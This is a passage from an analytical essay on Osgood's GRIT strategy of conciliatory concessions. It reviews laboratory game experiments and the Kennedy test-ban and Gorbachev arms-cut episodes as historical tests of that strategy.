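Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, compared four scripted strategies over 30 trials. Their version of GRIT began with a general statement of intent, announced particular moves before making them, and sometimes retaliated when participants exploited it. A competitive strategy also made announcements, but used them to deceive. The other two were tit for tat, played without communication, and a control that cooperated half the time. GRIT drew more cooperation than any other strategy from both the 32 individuals and the 32 groups that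 took part. The result for groups is useful because governments also decide collectively, and earlier research had found that groups preferred less conciliatory methods than individuals did.

However, the comparison with tit for tat was not quite fair, because the GRIT script included messages and the tit-for-tat script did not. The messages alone might have made the difference. Comparing GRIT with the deceitful script does not settle this, because the two differed in their moves as well as their honesty. The samples were also small. If the experimenters divided the volunteers evenly, each script was tested on only eight individuals and eight groups.

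Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, separated the effects of strategy and communication. Forty men and 40 women played a game that Betz presented as an arms race, with six choices per move instead of two. Their simulated opponent played either GRIT or tit for tat, and either communicated or stayed silent. GRIT drew more cooperation overall, and GRIT with communication drew the most. One likely reason communication helped is that GRIT can be hard to interpret. An opponent may take cooperation just after a rebuff for a mistake or a weakness unless the player explains it, whereas tit for tat is fairly easy to work out from its moves.

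Betz also found that people took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit for tat, although communication made them less likely to deceive it. Some arithmetic shows why this might happen. In the prisoner's dilemma given earlier, a player gets 3 when both cooperate, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 when both defect. Suppose a lenient conciliator retaliates once for every two times it is exploited, a firm one retaliates every time, and both then return to cooperating. Over six rounds, a player who meets them gets these totals.

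| Player's behaviour | Against tit for tat | Against a lenient conciliator | Against a firm conciliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Always defects | 14 | 20 | 18 |

Constant exploitation leaves a player worse off against tit for tat, better off against the lenient conciliator, and neither against the firm one. Osgood's safeguard was to keep the stakes small until the other side reciprocated, which an ordinary two-choice game with fixed payoffs doesn't allow. Betz thought GRIT might need modifying to avoid exploitation, but combining it with tit for tat had no advantage over GRIT alone when 120 people later played a similar six-choice game.

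### Moving first and carrying on

Osgood's initiator moves before its rival, which should be the worst position in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival can exploit a concession it has already seen. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) tested this with 96 people, half of them women, who played 30 trials against a scripted opponent. The script cooperated on half of the first ten trials and all of the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. Some people chose before the script, some after it, and some at the same time.

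The conciliatory strategy produced more cooperation in all three orders, including when people saw the script's move before choosing their own. Those who moved after the control script cooperated less than people in the other orders, so seeing the other's move first did make exploitation more tempting. Lindskold concluded that GRIT works even when the initiator is exposed in this way, as initiators usually are in real conflicts. The result is encouraging for Osgood, but the control was a weak comparison because it cooperated half the time regardless of what people did. This experiment had no tit-for-tat opponent, which would at least have rewarded people for cooperating.

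The two Lindskold experiments gave different results on how long the benefit lasts. In the 1979 study, people who had faced the conciliatory strategy were still cooperating more during the last ten trials, when the script no longer punished exploitation. In the study by Lindskold and Collins, all four scripts cooperated consistently and without announcements in the last ten trials, and GRIT's advantage had disappeared by the end. Perhaps steady cooperation eventually wins people over regardless of what came before, or perhaps those who had faced GRIT began to exploit it once it stopped retaliating. Ten trials are a very short test of Osgood's instruction to continue for a considerable time without an answer. The experiments also used a stranger who had cooperated on half of ten trials, which is a much milder opponent than an enemy of fifteen years.

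Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. Both the laboratory and international studies found that a policy of general reciprocity usually wins an adversary's cooperation if one side also takes unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. Patchen therefore gives these initiatives a smaller role than Osgood did, relying mainly on reciprocity and reserving initiatives for when the two sides are stuck competing.

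A game from a more recent experiment illustrates how such an initiative can raise the players' combined score. *(Re)building Cooperation* tested whether a cognitive intervention helps people cooperate. Participants played seven rounds against a computer that followed tit for tat but always defected on the fourth. Each player received 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 7 and the other received 1. Suppose both cooperate for the first three rounds. A participant who then copies the computer's previous move each round alternates retaliation with the computer and scores 1, 7, 1 and 7 over the last four rounds. A participant who keeps cooperating despite the defection scores 1, 5, 5 and 5. The participant's total is 16 either way, but the two players together earn 10 points a round after a forgiven defection and only 8 if the retaliation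 continues.

In most of these games, players also learn each other's moves immediately and without error, so they do not need Osgood's rule about verification. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, used a game closer to actual arms control. A player could ask to inspect the other's armaments before the move that determined the payoffs, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. Players may therefore learn something from a refusal, and Pilisuk examined how they used inspections to communicate their intentions.

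These experiments address a different problem from Kydd's model. Every volunteer was playing a prisoner's dilemma and so had the payoffs of a hostile party. The experiments show that a conciliatory strategy can draw cooperation even from people with those payoffs, as long as the game continues. They do not show whether a concession helps people tell a benign rival from a hostile one. They also do not show whether anyone would choose to concede first, because the scripted initiator had nothing to lose.

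### Testing the size of the first step

To test Kydd's model, Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University's experimental economics laboratory. Each session included 24 to 43 separate two-round games, and the experiment produced 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired players at random, made each one benign or hostile by assigning the corresponding payoffs, and told both players the level of trust (one third, one half or two thirds) and the stakes ratio (from 0.2 to 2).

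After both players had made their first choice, each saw what the other had done and guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Each also stated how confident they were in the guess, from 50 to 100 per cent. They then played the second round for the main stakes.

The experimenters deliberately made cooperation easy. The model predicted that benign players would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that every benign pair would cooperate in the second round in 14 of them. The experimenters reasoned that a theory that fails even in favourable conditions probably won't explain behaviour elsewhere, while a success would justify harder tests. Another reason was that people in preliminary trials at the lowest level of trust had cooperated much less than the model predicted, which led the experimenters to add the two higher levels.

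The students' choices moved in the direction that Kydd predicted. Hostile players' cooperation fell sharply as the first-round stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4 of the main stakes, then fell more slowly. Benign players cooperated at about the same rate at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then became more cautious. The difference in cooperation between the two types was therefore greatest at intermediate stakes.

Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of first-round concessions at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign, and a benign player was less than one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to concede at the lowest stakes but more than five times as likely at the highest. The students' reported trust rose more after a concession at higher stakes. After both players had cooperated in the first round,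 benign players were also more willing to cooperate in the second if the first-round stakes had been high.

Benign pairs cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate. The model predicts this pattern only at low trust. At moderate and high trust, it predicts that benign pairs will always cooperate in the second round, whatever the first-round stakes. Yet intermediate stakes helped at these levels too, most clearly at high trust. People apparently wanted reassurance even when the odds favored cooperating without it.

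The amount of cooperation was much less encouraging. The table compares the students with the model at some of the points where the model predicts the most cooperation.

| Benign pairs cooperating in the second round | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust of two thirds, first-round stakes equal to the main stakes | 100% | 54% |
| Trust of one third, first-round stakes of 0.8 or 1 | 100% | 20–40% |

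The best result at high trust was 54 per cent. Averaged over all three levels of trust, the best result was just over 40 per cent, at first-round stakes of 0.6. At low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes. These figures make individual players look more suspicious than they were, because a pair succeeded only if both players cooperated, just as ending an arms race requires both governments. If two players decide independently and each cooperates 73 per cent of the time, both will cooperate only about 54 per cent of the time.

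The students were significantly worse at reassuring each other when trust was low, despite Kydd's optimism about mistrustful rivals. Low trust narrows the range of first steps that can work, which may explain part of this, but the students also failed at stakes well inside that range.

### Why benign players held back

One player's caution can make caution sensible for everyone else. Suppose trust is two thirds and hostile players always defect in the last round. If every benign player cooperates, the other side has a two-in-three chance of cooperating, so cooperation is the better choice. If a quarter of benign players defect out of fear, that chance falls to one half, and a benign player who learned nothing in the first round does no better on average by cooperating than by defecting. If trust is one half, even a few fearful players make defection the better choice.

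Fear of other people's mistakes cannot explain all of the failures, though. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, given how the other students actually behaved, and found that benign players still defected 43.4 per cent of the time under those conditions. At high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents over the game, compared with 65 cents for defecting. The students did not improve with practice either, as their behaviour hardly changed between the early and late games of a session.

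The players who held back may in some cases have disliked risk, but they also drew different conclusions from what they saw. When the other player made a concession, their trust in that player rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes interpret this as irrational pessimism of the kind that offensive realists attribute to states. That is plausible, but the students reported their beliefs after making their first choice. Someone who has just defected against a cooperative stranger has a motive to think the stranger was probably hostile anyway, so the defection may have caused some of the pessimism.

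Many benign players did take the risk, and more of them did so where the model predicted they would. The pessimism was therefore a trait of particular people, not a result of the situation everyone shared. Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw had similarly found, in experiments with ordinary citizens, that some people are disposed to assume the worst and others are not. If officials differ in the same way, a concession that convinces one foreign minister may not convince the next. A government choosing the size of a first step would then have to consider who will judge it as well as what each side stands to lose.

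The students could not talk to each other, so the experiment left out the announcements Osgood recommended. Communication made GRIT more effective in Betz's experiment, so allowing it here might have produced some of the missing cooperation.

### From students to governments

Policymakers are older than undergraduates and know more about arms control. Yoder and Haynes argue that these differences matter little for their main result, because if inexperienced students respond to costly concessions as the model predicts, experienced officials should too. They accept that officials might also cooperate more often than the students did, in which case the experiment makes reassurance look harder than it is. But they point out that many of their subjects were studying economics at a highly ranked programme and probably understood the incentives better than most people. Officials could also be more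 cautious than students, since a minister who trusts the wrong government may lose office.

The payments were small, and the losses from misplaced trust were smaller. A student who cooperated over the main stakes and met a defector got nothing, instead of the 33 cents that mutual defection would have brought. No student went home poorer for having trusted someone. Jervis put the most weight on this loss. In the earlier example where it was much larger, the only workable first steps were smaller than any the students faced. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether people would find a workable concession when misplaced trust could be ruinous, though the low rates of cooperation over a few cents are not encouraging.

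The experimenters assigned types to the players, which guaranteed that some were benign, and told everyone how common the benign players were. Governments have no such guarantee, so the experiment cannot refute Rosato's pessimism about reading their intentions. It can still show that people revise their opinion of a stranger who gives something up, which is one part of what Osgood's strategy depends on.

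The assigned payoffs also did not fully control what players wanted. The model predicts that hostile players will never cooperate at the highest first-round stakes, yet they made more than 15 per cent of the concessions there. Some may have misunderstood the game, and others may have disliked taking a stranger's money. Experimenters cannot easily remove ordinary decency from their subjects, so laboratory games may include fewer truly hostile players than intended.

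Unequal power is even harder to study with these designs. Yoder and Haynes gave both players in a pair the same level of trust and the same stakes, and Lindskold varied who moved first, which changes who is exposed but not who is stronger. The cheapest concessions in the students' game offer indirect evidence, since a very strong party may also have little to lose by a friendly act. Those concessions barely distinguished benign players from hostile ones. But the students who received them were as secure as those who made them. A weak party that misjudges a strong one could lose far more than 33 cents, and has more reason to doubt a friendly act that risks little.

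## Kennedy's 1963 test-ban initiatives

Unlike the students at Purdue, who were strangers playing for a dollar, the American and Soviet governments had almost gone to war over Cuba eight months before they began exchanging concessions in June 1963. President Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would halt nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union responded in several ways, and eight weeks later the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The diplomatic record supports the claim that Kennedy's speech helped along a treaty both governments already had reasons to want. Advocates of GRIT make a stronger claim, often citing these months as proof that the strategy works.

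### Deadlock over inspections

By the late 1950s, fear of radioactive fallout had made a test ban popular around the world. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, the United States and Britain joined a moratorium that autumn, and the three began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the failure of these talks largely to a dispute about verification.

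Underground tests were the main obstacle because they can be hard to distinguish from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower's government also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The dispute was another example of the security dilemma, since inspections that reassured the Americans would have made the Soviet Union feel more exposed.

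The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Meanwhile the two governments negotiated over how many inspections a year a test ban would allow. American negotiators had first asked for about 20 and later treated eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Soviet negotiators had offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. The smallest gap between what Kennedy would consider and what Khrushchev had offered was two inspections a year. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work.

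A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would have avoided the problem of on-site inspection, since such tests could be detected without visiting the site. The United States had suggested one in 1959 and 1961, and it presented a draft with Britain in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963.

### From the speech to the treaty

Norman Cousins, an antinuclear campaigner who edited the *Saturday Review*, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* describes his visit to Khrushchev's country retreat that April. Khrushchev was angry about the inspection numbers. After six hours he accepted Kennedy's explanation that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", but said that "the next move" was up to Kennedy.

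Cousins returned to Washington and urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War. According to the historian Peter Kuznick, in American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), Cousins also sent a 16-page draft, which the speechwriter Ted Sorensen and other close advisers built on. Kennedy and Sorensen hid the contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment because they feared officials there would try to stop the speech, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*.

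In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that both countries had a deep interest in halting the arms race. His concession, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, was that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume. He also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

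The table shows the main steps that followed. None of the steps marked as reciprocal rested on a signed agreement.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy halts atmospheric tests as long as other states do not test there | Unilateral, with a condition |
| June | Soviet authorities let the public hear and read the speech, and do not test | Reciprocal |
| 15 June | Khrushchev halts production of strategic bombers | Reciprocal |
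| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline | Negotiated |
| Early July | Khrushchev accepts a ban that leaves out underground tests | Reciprocal, in answer to an old Western offer |
| 25 July | Negotiators agree the treaty, which ministers sign on 5 August | Negotiated |
| Autumn | Both governments declare support for a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Reciprocal, after talks |
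| Late 1963 and 1964 | Both governments cut military budgets, fissile-material production and troops in Germany | Reciprocal, after private talks |

The first Soviet responses required little sacrifice but were unusual. Bunn (2023) says in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that the authorities switched off their radio jammers so that citizens could hear the speech on Voice of America, and printed it in full in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. The Soviet government never formally announced a halt to tests, but carried none out. Clinton St. Quarterly also lists the order on bombers, which came five days after the speech.

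The hotline gave the two governments a direct link for use in a crisis. Then, in early July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Kimball (2013), in *JFK's American University Speech Echoes Through Time*, treats this as the decisive change in the Soviet position. According to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' oral histories, the Western governments had long favoured such a partial ban as an alternative to a full one.

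Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British minister Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. Harriman's account of the meeting, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, shows that the speech had not made Khrushchev more flexible about inspections. He began by withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

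A partial ban needed no inspectors, and Khrushchev said the two sides had no differences about it. The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. It ended open-air testing by the three signatories, but France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. Underground testing continued for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* points out.

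### Etzioni's account of the thaw

Etzioni analysed these events in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He took Kennedy's speech and test halt as the opening concessions, and the quick Soviet gestures as responses. Few of these moves changed the military balance, and according to Clinton St. Quarterly, neither side gave up anything that closed off its future options. Etzioni's gradualism relied on symbolic gestures and did not require larger concessions at the start.

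Etzioni judged that the gestures improved how each side saw the other. The critics' warnings did not come true, and the Soviet government both reciprocated and began to offer its own initiatives. Washington then had to answer these or weaken the new mood, but answering them could mean losing control of the process. Etzioni thought this was why the exchange stalled in the autumn. The administration felt that hopes for further agreements were running too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching.

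The record of the Moscow meeting supports part of this account. Besides the test ban, Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a freeze on military budgets, and observation posts at railway junctions, airfields and ports to prevent a surprise attack. He was even willing to accept Western inspectors at posts on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford say that Harriman and Hailsham expressed only token interest in the wider Soviet agenda and concentrated on the test ban. The day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was "a good beginning" and asked again for the non-aggression pact (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963).

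Osgood's rules offer little guidance for when an adversary responds with more than the initiator's allies and voters will accept. Kennedy needed the support of West Germany, which had the most to fear from a deal that Washington and Moscow made without it, and of two thirds of the Senate. Horowitz's worry about the people at home applied when concessions succeeded as well as when they failed.

Etzioni already believed the theory he was testing, and his list of concessions ended early. Matthew Bunn writes in an article for the Belfer Center that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Lyndon Johnson after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Bunn's father George, a former arms control negotiator, and the historian David Holloway describe these steps in *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998). They report that private talks led both governments to restrain their military budgets and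 to cut actual or planned production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads. The Soviet Union also withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany.

The fissile-material cuts of 1964, which Britain joined, show how these arrangements worked. The governments consulted informally, and then each announced its own reductions. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". It was quicker than negotiating in Geneva, where the arguments had gone on for years, but the cuts applied only to new production. Each government kept its existing stockpile, so neither side risked much if the other cheated.

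The exchanges ended after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam the following year. Bunn and Holloway blame both events for the growing distrust. The thaw that Etzioni thought had stalled in the autumn of 1963 therefore continued more quietly for about another year.

### Why Khrushchev accepted the treaty

The best evidence that Kennedy's speech influenced Khrushchev is that he accepted a partial test ban within a month of it, after refusing one for years. Khrushchev called the speech wise and courageous on 15 July, and on 26 July he told Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Burr and Montford conclude that the speech, together with secret messages between the leaders, "broke the ice".

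Kennedy's speech cannot explain why the Moscow talks took place, because he announced them in it. The United States had also proposed a draft partial ban ten months before the speech. Five weeks after Kennedy halted atmospheric tests, Khrushchev told Harriman that he could "see no deeds following words as yet". When Harriman suggested that the Soviet side should produce some deeds, Khrushchev laughed and called it a good division of labour, with Moscow supplying the deeds and Washington the words. He was teasing, but he evidently did not regard the test halt as much of a concession.

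Kennedy's pledge not to test in the atmosphere gave up future tests but stopped none that were under way, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had exploded a weapon there since the end of 1962. He could resume if anyone else did, and he could keep testing underground in the meantime. An American government that thought it was ahead in warhead design and wanted to stay there might well have made the same offer. In Kydd's terms, the concession was too small to prove much about American intentions.

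American generals thought the halt had military drawbacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that only tests "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a world in which any country could test was more dangerous than one with a treaty. The Chiefs accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. Burr and Montford note that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

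Kennedy ran more risk at home than abroad. He had bypassed his defence and foreign policy departments, and the *Columbus Dispatch* called the speech an "appeasement cue". Khrushchev told Harriman that it had "demanded great deal of courage". If Khrushchev meant this, he may have learned more about Kennedy from the political risk than from the test halt, much as American officials later learned about Gorbachev from his reforms. But he may have been flattering Kennedy, since he wanted a good deal more from him that summer.

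The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want an agreement, and they wrote to each other about a test ban on the day the crisis ended, 28 October 1962. But the inspection dispute continued, and Khrushchev still rejected a partial ban for more than six months afterwards. The crisis probably explains why the leaders kept trying, but something else must explain why Khrushchev changed his position when he did.

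Cousins's visits led to the speech, so they are hard to treat as a rival explanation, but they change the story of who moved first. Kuznick writes that Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression treaty and an end to all tests soon after the crisis, and that Kennedy's response was lukewarm. Khrushchev also returned to his offer of two or three inspections, after a year of refusing any, and the Americans asked for more. He told Cousins that it was Kennedy's turn. Moscow could therefore have seen Kennedy's speech as a late answer to Soviet concessions.

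The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing of the test ban better than the missile crisis does. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks with Soviet leaders while Harriman was negotiating the treaty. On 18 July, Harriman reported a theory in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev wanted the ban chiefly to isolate China. If China refused to sign when nearly every other country had, it would lose support in Africa and other poor regions where it competed with Moscow for influence. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had just told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join to put China under great pressure.

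Harriman called the theory "too nebulous" to accept, and nothing Khrushchev said to him confirmed it. On 15 July Khrushchev avoided the subject of China and joked that Harriman should go to Peking if he could get a visa. Kennedy had told Harriman to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to hints about it. His silence is weak evidence either way, because a communist leader was unlikely to admit to an American that he was using a treaty against another communist country. Kennedy's advisers also had China in mind, and hoped a treaty would slow its bomb programme or at least leave the country isolated.

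The state of the Soviet economy is more relevant to the later cuts than to the treaty. Khrushchev told Harriman that he would reduce missile spending even without an agreement, because the country had enough missiles, and that he planned to spend 5.8 billion roubles on chemical fertiliser. He insisted that he was not asking for help, so he may have exaggerated how freely he could choose. Still, if he meant to cut missile spending anyway, the Soviet budget cut that followed is poor evidence that an American concession had persuaded him. He would have been seeking credit for a cut he already planned, and perhaps an American cut in return.

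The documents suggest several causes. The missile crisis made an agreement urgent, and the deadlock over inspectors left a partial ban as the only one available. The split with China gave Khrushchev another use for it. Kennedy's speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept an American proposal he had previously refused, and may have led to an earlier treaty. Nobody can say whether he would have accepted it that summer without the speech, and the effect of one concession cannot be isolated from a single case in which so much changed within a year.

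### Kennedy and Osgood's rules

Kennedy's approach resembled GRIT most closely in its public explanation. He announced a new policy of reducing tension, took a visible step as part of it, and kept the forces needed to retaliate. The Soviet Union could easily check the step because instruments could detect atmospheric tests from far away. Kennedy's aides had informally consulted the Soviet government before the speech, which departs from Osgood's preference for surprise but matches the advice Bidgood and Revill now give.

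Bunn and Holloway nevertheless classify the test halt as conditional reciprocity, meaning an offer to act only if the other side responds in a specified way. They think this approach produced more results in the Cold War than GRIT or tit for tat. Their label is a little too strict, because Kennedy began the halt without waiting for a Soviet promise, and Osgood also allowed an initiator to take back a step that the adversary abused. But Kennedy specified the response he required, whereas Osgood would have left its form open. The budget, fissile-material and troop cuts were further from GRIT, because each government had sounded out the other before it acted.

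The episode also lacked the planned series of steps that Osgood proposed. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Because the Soviets responded within days, the episode never tested the most demanding part of Osgood's plan, which was continuing to take steps without a response.

It is doubtful that anyone in the White House was following Osgood. Bunn says that Kennedy's initiative drew on Osgood's ideas, and the Belfer Center article says Kennedy knew Osgood's 1962 book, but neither cites a document or a witness. The ideas were also available in Osgood's chapter of *The Liberal Papers*, a 1962 collection edited by James Roosevelt, a Democratic congressman. But Bundy said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT. He may have forgotten, and he could not have known everything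 Kennedy or Sorensen had read. The draft that Sorensen is known to have used came from Cousins, who had gone to Moscow and asked Khrushchev what he wanted.

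## Gorbachev's unilateral cuts and the 1991 nuclear withdrawals

Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions for almost four years while the United States gave little back, something Kennedy never had to do. After becoming Soviet leader in March 1985, he halted nuclear tests, accepted an unequal missile treaty and agreed to leave Afghanistan. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return. American officials argued throughout about whether he meant it. Both governments' papers from these years, now partly open, show how each step affected the people he hoped to persuade.

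### Pauses in testing

In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. Gorbachev also continued an earlier Soviet pause in testing anti-satellite weapons and asked Washington to match it. According to Bunn and Holloway, the administration responded with an anti-satellite test of its own. In 1986, however, Congress imposed a one-year ban on funding tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union continued its pause. Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995, so one of the early steps won a concession from Congress, though not from the president.

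The political scientist Alexander George thought the nuclear moratorium too conditional to count as GRIT, according to *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, a statistical study of American and Soviet behaviour by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff. Kydd's model suggests another reason it failed to impress Washington. A pause in testing destroys no weapons, and the government that declares it can end it at any time. A hostile Soviet leadership that wanted to slow American weapons research would therefore have made the same offer. Kennedy's test halt had the same weakness, but in 1963 both governments wanted a treaty.

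### The INF Treaty and Afghanistan

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was negotiated, but Gorbachev secured it largely by making concessions. Nogee, in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, an analysis from the time, says that he moved towards American positions by accepting the "zero option", under which neither side would keep any of these missiles. The treaty covered all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them by 1991, according to Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. The Soviet missiles destroyed included the Oka, known in the West as the SS-23, which Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count among the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

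Gorbachev also agreed to let American inspectors, whom Khrushchev had regarded as spies, visit Soviet missile sites. Washington could learn more from this arrangement than from a test moratorium, because a government that planned to frighten Western Europe with these missiles would not have destroyed them in front of witnesses. But the arrangement left the long-range arsenals untouched, so a sceptic could reasonably reply that the Soviet Union had given up only weapons it could do without.

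The treaty, Gorbachev's largest concession so far, won over the American officials who dealt with him directly but did not speed up the next treaty. Kieninger, in a paper on George Shultz's diplomacy, credits the secretary of state with helping Reagan and Gorbachev build "an upward spiral of trust". Soviet leaders hoped to sign START, a treaty halving strategic weapons, before Reagan left office. But documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018) show Frank Carlucci at the Defense Department and Colin Powell at the White House holding Shultz back. The navy objected to limits on its cruise missiles, and Vice-President George Bush, who was running for president, needed conservative votes.

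In 1988 Gorbachev agreed to withdraw all Soviet troops from Afghanistan by 15 February 1989. American officials welcomed this but drew few conclusions from it about his wider aims. That December Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's ambassador that the Soviets would probably meet the deadline. He dismissed Gorbachev's proposals for a ceasefire and a UN peacekeeping force, and attributed Moscow's approaches to one of the resistance leaders to "Soviet desperation". Other observers suspected that Moscow was adding new conditions to the withdrawal. The last troops left on time. The withdrawal was fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since a hostile government might also abandon a war it was losing, but it showed that Gorbachev had kept a promise with a public deadline.

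### The speech of 7 December 1988

As late as the summer of 1988, Soviet officials treated troop cuts in Europe as something to trade for Western cuts. In June, Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for American studies, hinted to Gorbachev that a unilateral reduction in tanks might impress the European public and prompt the next American president to move faster. By late October the strategic arms treaty had stalled, and Gorbachev decided to act alone. He told his advisers he wanted a speech that would be "Fulton in reverse", the opposite of Winston Churchill's 1946 warning about an iron curtain across Europe.

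Gorbachev presented the idea to the Politburo on 3 November. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who kept a diary, thought he was "clearly nervous", with the defence minister in the room. Gorbachev did not say how large the cuts would be, and mentioned only at the end that they would be unilateral.

Gorbachev promised most of the reductions within two years, according to the Soviet mission's English text, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *U.N. Address*. The table compares the reductions with two estimates from the following weeks. Total Soviet strength and the ratios to NATO come from the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), a conservative briefing that urged caution. The figures for Soviet forces in Eastern Europe come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

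| Promised cut | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 500,000 troops | About 5.1 million in the Soviet armed forces |
| Six tank divisions withdrawn from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disbanded | 14 Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe |
| 50,000 troops in the same three countries | About 500,000 stationed there |
| 10,000 tanks in Europe, half of them from those three countries | The Warsaw Pact would still have two tanks for each NATO tank |
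| 8,500 artillery systems in Europe | The Pact would still have five for every two |
| 800 combat aircraft in Europe | The Pact would still have three for every two |

The plan would cut Soviet manpower by about a tenth, but it would remove a much larger share of the forces NATO feared. The Soviet Union would withdraw more than 40 per cent of its tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault landing troops and the river-crossing units an attacking army would need. Gorbachev also said that the remaining divisions would lose many of their tanks and become "clearly defensive".

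Bunn and Holloway note that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe went further than anything NATO had asked of the Soviet Union in 14 years of talks. They classify the cuts as GRIT because Gorbachev announced a series of steps and carried them out without requiring a response. But he only implicitly invited the West to reciprocate, and a cut of 500,000 troops was too large to be the small first step in Osgood's plan. It fits the plan better as a late step in a series that began with the test moratorium. Goldstein and Freeman, whom Schneider and colleagues cite, saw a carefully drafted plan behind the whole series and called it a "super-version" of GRIT. The Soviet papers suggest more improvisation, since Gorbachev turned to a unilateral cut only after the negotiated route had failed.

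### How Washington judged the speech

Two weeks before the speech, American intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would hold out for a negotiated agreement, because it made more sense to trade reductions than to give them away. They thought the Soviets might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect, and warned that Moscow might present a reorganisation of its forces as a cut.

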